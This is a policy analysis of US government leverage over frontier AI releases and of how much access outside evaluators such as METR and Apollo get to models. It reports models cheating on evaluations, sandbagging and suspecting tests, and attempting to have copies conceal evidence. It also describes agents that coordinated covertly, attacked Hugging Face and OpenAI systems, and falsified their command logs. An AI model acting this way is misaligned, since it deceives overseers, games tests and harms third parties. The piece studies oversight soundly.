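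Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has overturned three major panel rulings that favoured the executive since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The exclusion stands unless the court overturns this ruling too. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that federal contractors who rely on Claude still face legal risk despite Anthropic's victory in California (2026, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*).

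On 20 November Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Those limits are much broader than the two bans in the court record. The Pentagon had used Anthropic's models to support operations against Iran even after the talks collapsed, according to the same account.

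### The June order and the export ban

The government had meanwhile gained a role in deciding when developers could release their models. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and on 2 June Trump signed an executive order in response. Reddy, in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, describes how the order works. National security agencies build a classified test of models' cyber abilities. A developer may ask whether its unreleased model scores highly enough to count as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose trusted partners who also get the model early. These would typically be organisations that need to fix their systems before attackers can use the model.

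One clause provides that nothing in the order authorises compulsory licensing or advance approval of AI models. Just Security, a law and policy journal, added that the order invokes no statute that could support such a system, so the courts would quickly stop any attempt to impose one.

On 12 June the government used a different power to restrict two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to the America First Policy Institute, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company that it could not provide them to foreign persons. Anthropic had launched Fable 5, the version for general use with reduced abilities in fields such as cyber and biology, three days earlier. It withdrew both models, presumably because it could not reliably separate foreign users from American ones, and restored them on 1 July. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, attributes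 the directive to general concern about technologies essential to national security and to a disagreement over a jailbreak that adversaries might exploit.

The legal basis was doubtful. American export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. But an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog points out that a model's potential answers do not exist until someone asks for them, and that the Commerce Department has itself held that potential access is not a release. The department could in principle have put the models on its list of controlled items instead, but the Trump administration had rescinded the Biden-era rule that would have created a category for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, in May 2025.

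Two weeks later, on 26 June, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. It limited the release at the government's request, and Altman called this "bad news". RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI objected to this kind of process becoming the long-term default. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI permission to launch the models widely.

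### Licensing in all but name

Conner (2026), a technology policy specialist, calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal publication Lawfare. Conner says the secret framework leaves questions open, including which models it covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. British officials have had reason to worry about that last question since the summer.

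Conner makes the argument at more length in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. He concedes that no single step creates a licence, but says the government now sets the standard a model must meet, influences who gets it early and decides when the public may have it. The export ban made the voluntary part of the system hard to refuse. OpenAI had watched the government force a competitor's models off the market, so it had good reason to agree when officials asked it to delay. Conner warns that a president could use the same power to help a company in which his family had invested, or to give one political party early access to a model before an election.

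People with very different politics agree about the order's effect. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, called the order an involuntary approval system on the day OpenAI limited GPT-5.6. The free-market James Madison Institute fears that a government able to block a developer's revenue can extract concessions, possibly including control over what a model tells its users.

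The administration says the framework is voluntary and balances cybersecurity against American leadership in AI. Its supporters at the America First Policy Institute say that companies already released powerful models to trusted defenders first, as OpenAI does in its own cyber programme, and that the order only standardises the practice. A staggered release can be a good safety measure. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* also sees value in the order, because any workable compulsory system would need a government test of when a model has become dangerous.

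Conner is right about June. OpenAI waited for permission, and it could reasonably have expected trouble if it had not. It is harder to establish whether every later release has needed permission. The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July 2026, and the government has refused to release it or any of the other 29 records it found, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that officials refused despite a September agreement with the nonprofit that had sued for the records. A real licensing system would be better in some ways. It would have public criteria, a deadline for the decision and a right of appeal, and a company that was refused would know why.

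### Can defence ties restrain an unsafe model?

Supporters of close ties with defence agencies can point out that two leading developers held back their best models in June because government officials were worried about them, something no evaluator has achieved. Nonprofits can publish warnings but have no power to take a product off the market.

That power did not come from defence contracts. The export rules applied to Anthropic even though the Pentagon was trying to remove the company from its systems when the Commerce Department acted on 12 June. The Pentagon's direct spending gives it modest influence. Its 2025 agreement with Anthropic was worth at most $100 million a year on average, while investors valued the company at almost $2 trillion in November 2026. The Pentagon's influence over its contractors is much greater. Anthropic estimated in court that the full ban would cost it several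 billion dollars in 2026 revenue, and more than 100 business customers contacted the company, worried about the designation. The Pentagon used this influence to try to remove Anthropic's safety limits.

The ties may help more by giving officials knowledge. Agencies that use a model every day learn what it can do, and security staff know which kinds of cyberattack would matter most. But the order's test measures only cyber ability. Weeks after the government allowed the general release or return to users of Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6, models from both families attacked real targets in UK AISI's July exercise, which testers ran with the cyber classifiers switched off. American officials may not have looked for that behaviour, or may have seen it and judged it acceptable. Outsiders can't tell which, because nobody has published what the officials tested.

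### Reasons to punish or to overlook

The opposite worry is that a government that buys models will punish a developer for the limits it sets and overlook the dangers of a useful model. There is good evidence for the first part, including a judge's finding of unlawful retaliation on a detailed record. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* interprets the export ban as further retaliation, describing an arbitrary system that the administration used against a company it disliked. But the request to OpenAI two weeks later weakens this interpretation, since OpenAI had just become a favoured military supplier. Conner, a critic of the administration, accepts that another government might have acted against Mythos too.

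There is less direct evidence that military demand makes officials overlook risks. No public document shows an official suppressing a dangerous result to protect a purchase. But the government's treatment of Anthropic suggests that its judgement of danger varied with its needs. It labelled the company a threat to national security while requiring it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months. In April, with the dispute in court, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, and according to news reports the National Security Agency had begun to use it. Lin thought this was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. The Pentagon also pressed for permission to use Claude in ways that Anthropic considered unreliable.

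The AI Now Institute, whose chief scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, criticised the nuclear classifier, has a more basic objection to these partnerships. In 2024 Khlaaf and two colleagues argued that debate about AI and national security focuses on the hypothetical risk that AI will help people develop chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. They said it neglects existing military uses in intelligence, surveillance and the selection of targets, where errors can kill civilians. They also warned that commercial models contain personal data that can be used for surveillance, and that adversaries can exploit the same widely available models. They proposed keeping military systems and personal data separate from commercial models.

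Events since then support much of this critique. The Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over surveillance and weapons, and none of the safety partnerships with CAISI, UK AISI or the NNSA tests models for either use. Outsiders could test a developer's biological safeguards thoroughly while nobody independent examined how a military customer used its model to select targets. AI Now's remedy is less convincing as a general answer. Separate military models would protect personal data, but armed forces would resist them because they would probably be weaker than commercial ones, and separation would not stop a commercial model from helping a terrorist. The neglect of military uses is a reason to test those too, but it doesn't make the biological work a distraction.

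### Keeping the roles apart

Emil Michael's roles show how completely the government has combined its functions. He negotiated with Anthropic as a buyer, wrote the memorandum that called it a security risk, and became vice chair of the White House task force on superintelligence. Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* reports his warning that the government will probably use export controls again on a company that does not "cooperate". When such an official makes a request, a developer can hardly tell whether he is worried about its model or wants a better contract.

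The simplest reform would be to give buying and testing to officials who do not answer to one another. The American testing centre is moving the other way, since three of its senior staff are due to join the White House. Under another reform, which Conner proposes, Congress would let the government block a release for a limited time, but the government would have to disclose the decision, a court could review it and Congress could overrule it. Several bills now before Congress would give the government some such power. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests that officials keep the necessary secrets by classifying the cyber test itself, but publish a rough threshold, such as the computing power used in training, so that developers know whether the rules cover them.

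Developers can do less to protect themselves. Putting safety cooperation and military sales in separate contracts is sensible, because a dispute over price or terms then need not end the testing. Separate contracts would not have helped Anthropic in February, when the president's order applied to every agency at once. Only a law could prevent that, for example by barring agencies from ending safety work with a developer for reasons unrelated to that work. A developer can also publish the limits it sets for government customers. Outsiders would then notice if a limit disappeared shortly before a new contract, and a rival that accepted weaker terms would find it harder to claim that they were the same.

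## How much an outside evaluator gets to see

METR said in 2024 that it had not audited GPT-4 or Claude, partly because it had lacked the access for a proper evaluation. It added that it did not need to be an auditor to do its main work, which was mostly developing methods that governments, companies or other evaluators could use. It hoped for formal arrangements committing developers to a certain level of access, but had none at the time.

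Developers have since shown evaluators a lot more, but they still decide case by case what to share. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described outside access to models' internals, source code and training data as "highly limited".

### Six levels of access

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates access to the model from information about it and time to study it. The table combines the first two, starting with the most limited access. Developers don't always grant access in this order. For example, they may share a model's reasoning text but keep its safeguards on.

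| What the evaluator gets | What it can assess | What it still can't assess |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | Whether an ordinary user can get dangerous help | What the model could do without its safeguards |
| An early model | The same risk, before release | Abilities the developer adds later |
| A model without safeguards | How much it could help an attacker who got past them | Whether it is really trying |
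| Its raw reasoning text | Cheating or deliberate failure that the model writes about | Motives it leaves out |
| Training information | Whether training taught the model to hide its motives, or showed it the test questions | Whether the developer's account is true, unless the evaluator can check the records |
| Model internals | Signs that the model recognises a test without writing so | How the company uses and monitors the model |

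An evaluator who wants to know whether a model could break into a company's network might build a practice network, see the model fail to get in, and report that the model can't hack. This conclusion could be wrong for a different reason at each level of access.

When an evaluator tests the public product, the model may fail a task because it refused to try or because a classifier blocked it. Charnock and colleagues add that limits on customers' use may stop the evaluator from making enough attempts for a reliable result. METR has evaluated models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and the Qwen family with "no company involvement", according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Those developers let anyone download their models, so outsiders can retrain them or study their internals without permission. In that respect, an evaluator can see more of DeepSeek's models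 than of most American ones.

Testing an early version of a model lets an evaluator find problems before customers do, but the developer may improve the model afterwards, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. Evaluators also often have little time. Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, while under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues explain that in one to three weeks an evaluator can run its existing tests but usually can't design new ones or repeat those that failed. In the example, the practice network might have had a fault that nobody had time to find.

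A small token budget can mislead in the same way. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a UK AISI test on simulated networks in which raising a model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved its performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at 100 million tokens, so the test did not find the model's limit.

Removing a model's safeguards lets the evaluator watch it attempt a break-in. If the model then fails, that is better evidence that it lacks the ability, though not conclusive. Fine-tuning the model on similar problems may bring out skills that ordinary requests miss, and an attacker with access to fine-tuning could do the same.

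The model might also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an evaluator who can read the unedited text may find a remark that a high score could delay the model's release. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), reading this text helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming deliberately, and it exposed many cases of cheating.

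Results from a later model, GPT-5.5, show why scores alone can be too reassuring. Apollo gave the model reason to believe that high scores might lead OpenAI to block its release or make it unlearn what it knew. GPT-5.5 still answered almost everything correctly. But in 52% of these samples, and none of the comparison samples, its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, meaning whether it does what its developers intend. The model may have behaved well because it suspected it was being tested.

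Reasoning text is useful evidence only if training has not taught the model to censor it. A developer that penalised a model each time it wrote about cheating might produce one that cheats without mentioning it. An evaluator therefore needs to know how the developer trained the model. In November 2025, OpenAI assured METR that it had put no direct pressure on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to hide misaligned reasoning and that it knew of no evidence contradicting METR's main results. METR published a summary of these assurances and stated that it had not verified them. Such assurances are better than none, because a company takes a bigger risk by lying in writing than by saying nothing. But if OpenAI had misunderstood its own training process, METR's summary would have repeated the mistake.

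After the Hugging Face break-in, METR listed what independent researchers would need to find the cause. The Decoder reports that this included being able to run all the models involved, read complete transcripts and interview staff. One aim would be to trace the behaviour to the training runs that had encouraged it.

Even with an honest account of training, an evaluator can't rule out that the model recognises a test but doesn't write about it. Researchers can look for this in the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. In the example, these might show that the model had identified the practice network as a fake. Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried full access of this kind on a closed model by January 2026, so most of the evidence for its value comes from openly available models and from developers' own work.

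### What METR saw of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, published on 26 June 2026, shows how much access a leading evaluator could expect before a release. OpenAI gave METR access, through its own servers, to the final version of the model, a "railfree" version (presumably one with its safeguards removed) and the raw reasoning text. It also supplied a guide to running the model in Codex, its programming tool, and updated answers to a METR questionnaire about risk. METR does not list fine-tuning access, training data or model internals among what it received.

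METR planned to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of software task that a model completes successfully half the time. Task length is judged by how long the task takes a skilled person. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it hid code in an intermediate submission to reveal the tests METR would use to mark its work. In another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The time horizon estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts.

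| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | about 11 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | more than 270 hours | beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

The top of the middle range, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. It is so high because discarding the cheating left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR did not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement.

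Cheating had affected METR's estimates much less for earlier models. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, counting it as success raised the estimate from about 2 hours 40 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes. For GPT-5.4, excluding successes that came from cheating lowered the estimate from about 13 hours to about six. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the highest estimate was at least 20 times the lowest. Deeper access would not fully solve this problem, because reading a model's reasoning text can show that it cheated but not whether it could have finished the task honestly. METR also needs tasks that are harder to cheat on.

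METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and was not significantly beyond the best existing models on software and research tasks. Because its own test was inconclusive, METR relied on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion was probably right, but the reliance on OpenAI's scores made it less independent than it looks.

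METR was also somewhat reassured that OpenAI had told it about incidents in which the model tried to deceive people or get around restrictions, including attempts to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR reasoned that if OpenAI could catch and report these, OpenAI would probably catch worse tendencies too. It would worry more if a later model showed far fewer problems, because that model might have learned to hide them.

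This reasoning has a weakness, since METR could count only the incidents that OpenAI had detected and chosen to share. METR acknowledged that a traditional pre-release test could not establish whether models were learning to evade OpenAI's monitoring. The weaknesses METR published in October showed the monitoring had gaps.

The evaluation took place under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication. METR had an informal understanding that these staff would check only for confidential information, and it reports that the review did not lead it to change any conclusions or soften its tone. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers, much as it had in 2024, not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Protecting trade secrets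 is a good reason for a review by lawyers and engineers, but a weaker reason to involve the communications team, whose job is to protect the company's reputation.

### The Frontier Risk Report

METR had tried a more ambitious arrangement earlier in 2026. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines how four companies were using AI agents internally, whether or not they planned to release the models. Testing a product just before launch can miss the risks of internal use, because a company's staff may work with a powerful model for months before customers see it.

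Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models at the time, including the raw reasoning text. They also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report from the approved information, its own tests and published sources.

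The companies had no right to approve the public report, although OpenAI had that right for the GPT-5.6 Sol post. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. METR found that the companies' internal agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them very hard to stop.

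Any company could leave the pilot before approving the disclosure of its information, and METR would then not reveal that the company had taken part. This probably made companies more willing to try an unfamiliar process. But a company with something alarming to hide had the most reason to leave, so the four that stayed may not be typical. Readers can't tell whether xAI, which is not among the four, declined, left partway or was never invited. METR could have reduced this problem by publishing how many companies started, without naming them.

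METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies influenced the option to leave silently and smaller decisions later, such as which redactions to contest. It stands by its findings, but it tried not to invite comparisons between companies and sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its main conclusions.

Leaving out weak claims is normal editorial practice, but not comparing companies withholds information that customers and regulators would want, such as whether one developer monitors its agents much less carefully than the others. A company that knows it will not be singled out also has less reason to improve.

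### Apollo's case for deeper access

In May 2026, the month the Frontier Risk Report came out, Apollo Research argued in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* that evaluators who see only a model's answers can no longer vouch for its behaviour. Apollo wrote it with AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI developers. The paper concerns evaluation awareness, a model's ability to notice a test and behave differently. A deceptive model with this ability could pass every test and misbehave after release.

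Apollo's best evidence comes from an experiment in which Apollo and OpenAI edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model and measured how often it took covert actions. Removing passages in which o3 suspected a test raised the rate from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a separate comparison, inserting such passages lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%.

Apollo also cites Anthropic's work on Mythos Preview. In 0.8% of cases, the model wrote that it might be in a test. In 6.5%, tools that read its internal activity found signs that it suspected this without writing it. When Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns linked to this suspicion in Mythos Preview and the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, certain kinds of misbehaviour increased somewhat.

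METR had independently raised a similar concern about Opus 4.6. In its March review of Anthropic's risk report on the model, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. But it thought evaluation awareness might have weakened Anthropic's tests, and it noted minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed.

Apollo asks for raw reasoning text, fine-tuning, models with fewer safeguards and access to activations. If a developer can suppress a model's suspicion that it is being tested, Apollo wants outsiders to have an equivalent method. More generally, it thinks outside evaluators should get whatever access the developer's own testers had, unless the developer can show that the evaluators don't need it.

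The evidence supports some of these requests better than others. The o3 experiment measured a change in behaviour, but it required editing the reasoning text, which is less intrusive than reading activations. Anthropic's figures are a stronger reason to share activations, although nobody can check directly whether a tool has correctly detected a model's awareness of being tested. Suppressing an internal pattern may also disturb the model in other ways, so some of the extra misbehaviour might not reflect how it would act in real use. Apollo's claim that evaluators must always assume this awareness materially affects their results is a sensible precaution, but the figures don't prove that it does so in every model.

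Giving outsiders the same tools as internal testers is the most practical of Apollo Research's requests, because the developer has already built them. Readers can also check whether a developer has done this by comparing the internal testing methods in its system card with those available to the outside evaluator. After the Hugging Face breach, Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) went further and called for evaluators' staff to work inside developers, because the breach arose from problems much earlier in development, which a test of the finished model could not reach.

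### The developers' objections

Developers worry about security, trade secrets and the staff time that outside evaluations would take. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) recommends giving assessors "only the minimum information necessary" and protecting training data and model weights. It adds that assessors should show they can handle privileged access before receiving it.

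The security objection is serious. Someone with a model stripped of its safeguards could use it to plan a cyberattack, and an evaluator's notes on how to defeat a classifier would help anyone who stole them. Outside evaluators are also smaller than the companies they test and may be easier to attack. METR, for example, had one of its access keys stolen. To limit the damage a leak could do, METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, which they discuss under a codename (METR, 2026).

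Deeper access can also reveal trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues cite the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible next word. These help an evaluator estimate how often a rare behaviour occurs without running thousands of attempts, but a rival could use them to work out details of the model's size and design. An evaluator that works with several developers might also unintentionally pass know-how from one to another.

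Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks. The model can stay on the developer's servers while evaluators study its internals through a controlled connection. Developers can issue temporary accounts that record everything an evaluator does, or keep the most sensitive documents in a supervised room, as other industries do with auditors. One staff member can coordinate requests to save engineers' time. Charnock and colleagues conclude that developers could already offer fine-tuning, next-word probabilities, the classifiers' responses and a detailed description of internal tests. Apollo suggests isolated testing environments for the most sensitive work, though it admits that the technical details are not yet settled.

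These measures would not remove the risk, but they weaken the case for refusing access altogether. The trade-secret objection is strongest for training data and methods, since an evaluator can't unlearn them, and much weaker for reasoning text, which OpenAI has given METR and Apollo since GPT-5.

OpenAI's guidance on running sound tests, published on 29 May 2026, nine days after Apollo's proposal, advises evaluators to check for cheating, refusals, faulty tasks and sandbagging, and to explain which claim each test supports. This is good advice, and OpenAI promises reasoning text where evaluators need it to assess deception. OpenAI also asks them to run at least a baseline test of its models through Codex. That is a reasonable minimum, but METR's early comparison suggested that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did much worse in Codex than in METR's own setup, so testing only in Codex could understate a model's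 abilities.

The guidance does not provide for access to activations, and it leaves open how outsiders should evaluate claims about misalignment, the subject of Apollo's proposal. It also makes the details that evaluators should publish "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns".

OpenAI went further in November, when it agreed to embedded work by four assessors. According to ITPro, OpenAI said assessors would get some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code and training data, depending on what each evaluation needed. But Mother Jones found that Apollo's terms let OpenAI withhold information on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property protection. Those grounds could cover almost any refusal. On 4 December EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had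 narrowed the four-month project. As a result, Apollo might be unable to determine whether the models could act against users or whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.

The Forum's principle of minimum necessary information is acceptable if the evaluator decides what is necessary, but under these terms the developer does. A developer should have to give a written reason for refusing access, as it should for rejecting an evaluator, and the evaluator should be free to publish a list of what it requested and did not receive. The list could describe a refused item as "training records for one model" without disclosing what the records contain.

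## Placing evaluators inside the company

Evaluators can only ask for records they know about, but those who work inside a developer can come across the rest by reading internal documents and hearing colleagues' concerns. Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outsiders do this in September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The three outside researchers who investigated that attack spent only six days on site.

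### The attack on Hugging Face

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the most detailed account. On 7 July OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tests in which each agent must break into a piece of software through one particular flaw and retrieve hidden text. Its creators estimate that 30–40% of the targets can't be broken into that way. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but they all downloaded software from the same internal store. On 8 July some of them, mostly agents with impossible tasks, discovered that they could leave each other messages in the names of the store's folders.

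About 1,200 agents joined the main message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. They soon found a way to produce the hidden text without breaking into anything, but they expected the automated scorer to check their transcripts and fail them for cheating. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the scorer worked. METR understands that OpenAI used no such check, so the agents could have got a perfect score by cheating, without attacking anyone. The agents also learned to falsify the record of their commands, and did so on a small scale in about 7% of the transcripts METR examined.

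OpenAI had already had a warning on 4 July, when heavy traffic from agents caused an outage in the software store. OpenAI found that agents had gained administrator access to the store. It replaced the store with a fresh copy on 6 July and approved a restart of the experiments the next day. The replacement erased an earlier message board, but agents were posting messages again within about a day.

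### Six days on site

The investigators were Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. OpenAI first invited them for two days from the evening of 29 July. It asked them back for two days in early August and two more in mid-August because they had raised questions about gaps in the data. They took no fee but used about $400,000 of free model credit.

The extra days changed what the team found. On the first two visits they worked from about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. On the last visit they received nearly 1,200, chosen to include every agent that had used the main message board. They then learned that "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages, which they had taken for a stage of some project, was the name of an agent coordinating hundreds of others. Cotra said the team's view of the incident "changed in big ways"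 over the six days, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. If OpenAI had kept to its original two days, METR's report would probably have missed how the agents organised themselves.

OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. OpenAI added one of them, whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The two sides agreed to leave out how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The researchers also could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own inquiry or its planned fixes.

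The investigation's dates ended on 13 July, but by 19 July agents had also broken into some of OpenAI's own infrastructure. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, said the investigation covered only a small part of what happened and "arguably not even the most important parts". He has a good case, because the break-in at OpenAI bears more directly on whether the company can control its agents.

Some of the limits were practical. The researchers could read the agents' logs only in OpenAI's offices. They could not run the unreleased model behind about 95% of the attacking agents, because OpenAI had shut it down and encrypted it. They had far too much text to read themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5%. METR found that these agents often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading, which made their analysis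 too favourable to the attackers. METR saw no sign that its analysis agents lied, but was not confident it would have noticed.

OpenAI deserves credit for inviting outsiders during its own inquiry and for giving them more data when they asked. METR called the exercise an excellent precedent. But OpenAI decided how long the researchers stayed, and on the second day the researchers could not have known how much they would learn on the sixth.

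### The September pledges

The attack also alarmed researchers at other companies and contributed to the resignation of one at Anthropic, whose warnings about the technology drew the attention of American lawmakers. In September Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling for a "slower pace" in developing the most advanced models, and he pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company. Sam Altman said on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same, and promised evaluators "employee-like access".

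This went well beyond evaluators' earlier placements. In a study published in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its agents. In October, METR published a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, carried out by one of its staff and one of Redwood's. Each dealt with a single system. An employee can search internal documents, follow discussions between teams and ask a colleague about something odd, and so may investigate a problem that nobody had listed in advance.

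CNBC pointed out that the two pledges left open who would pay the evaluators, what they would see and whom they would report to. Both companies then signed the White House Accord on 29 September. Each company settled the details in its own private negotiations.

### Anthropic's three tiers

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company equipment, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that the METR employees cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

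METR does not need Anthropic's approval to publish assessments of its risks, incidents and safety practices. Anthropic can require redactions only in limited areas, which include customer data, privileged information and certain details of model architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR may publicly challenge a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

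Anthropic is setting up three tiers of evaluators, with only METR in the top one. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information than METR but, like METR, can publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish anything.

SecureBio, which is in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards. For now, Anthropic can block the only outside review of this risk, where the public depends most on Anthropic's own interpretation. A full account of a biological test could help an attacker, but that is a reason for redactions, which the middle tier already allows.

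Bargaining may have improved the terms. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. The day before the announcement, METR publicly proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, permit timely publication and be open about the limits on access. METR's reputation and recent fundraising presumably helped by allowing it to turn down a bad offer. Smaller evaluators may have to accept what the developer gives them.

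Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to banking supervision, in which regulators keep resident examiners at the largest banks. Both kinds of examiner work on site and see records as staff produce them. But bank examiners work for the state and the bank can't remove them, whereas Anthropic chose METR, and nothing in the announced terms would stop Anthropic from ending the arrangement.

### OpenAI's four agreements

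On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce, a research lab that evaluates models. OpenAI and the assessors agreed a separate scope for each engagement, and OpenAI decides what access each engagement needs.

Apollo's placement is the most fully described. Apollo has six people working inside OpenAI for four months to test four claims: that training did not reward models for working against OpenAI, that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not tried it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. These are good claims to test, and the Hugging Face investigation could cover three of them only briefly or not at all.

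METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. Transluce will review the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will use its interpretability tools to watch and debug training runs.

The table compares these agreements with Anthropic's. It draws on the reports already cited, the terms OpenAI and Apollo published (as quoted by Zvi), and Mother Jones' account of who approves what.

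| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six | Six | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Length | No end date reported | Four months | Not reported | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | Not reported |
| Scope | Models, incidents, safety practices and risk management | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether it would notice | Misbehaviour in one training run; a study of monitoring is under discussion | OpenAI's alignment tests | Monitoring and debugging of training runs |
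| Systems seen | Roughly what Anthropic's risk teams see, with three exclusions | Selected models, training data and records, monitoring systems | Saved versions of the model from that run, its outputs and monitoring records | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents | "Deep access" to internal models and systems, not defined |
| Employees | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Those OpenAI approves; for others, Apollo must involve OpenAI first | No specific provision reported | Those OpenAI approves | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
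| Right to publish | No approval needed; narrow redactions that METR can dispute | Two reports, with redactions of confidential information | Findings, after redaction | Findings, after redaction, but nothing on internal-only models | Some of what it learns |

### Short of employee-like access

Critics compared the agreements with Altman's words. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. She said to "imagine being an 'employee'" without that access and with only approved colleagues to talk to. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports her view that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees.

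Staff messages show what people knew before an incident and what they did about it. After the July attack, an evaluator with access to them could have checked how staff interpreted the outage of 4 July and why they restarted the tests three days later. Finished reports seldom record these details, and interviewees may misremember them.

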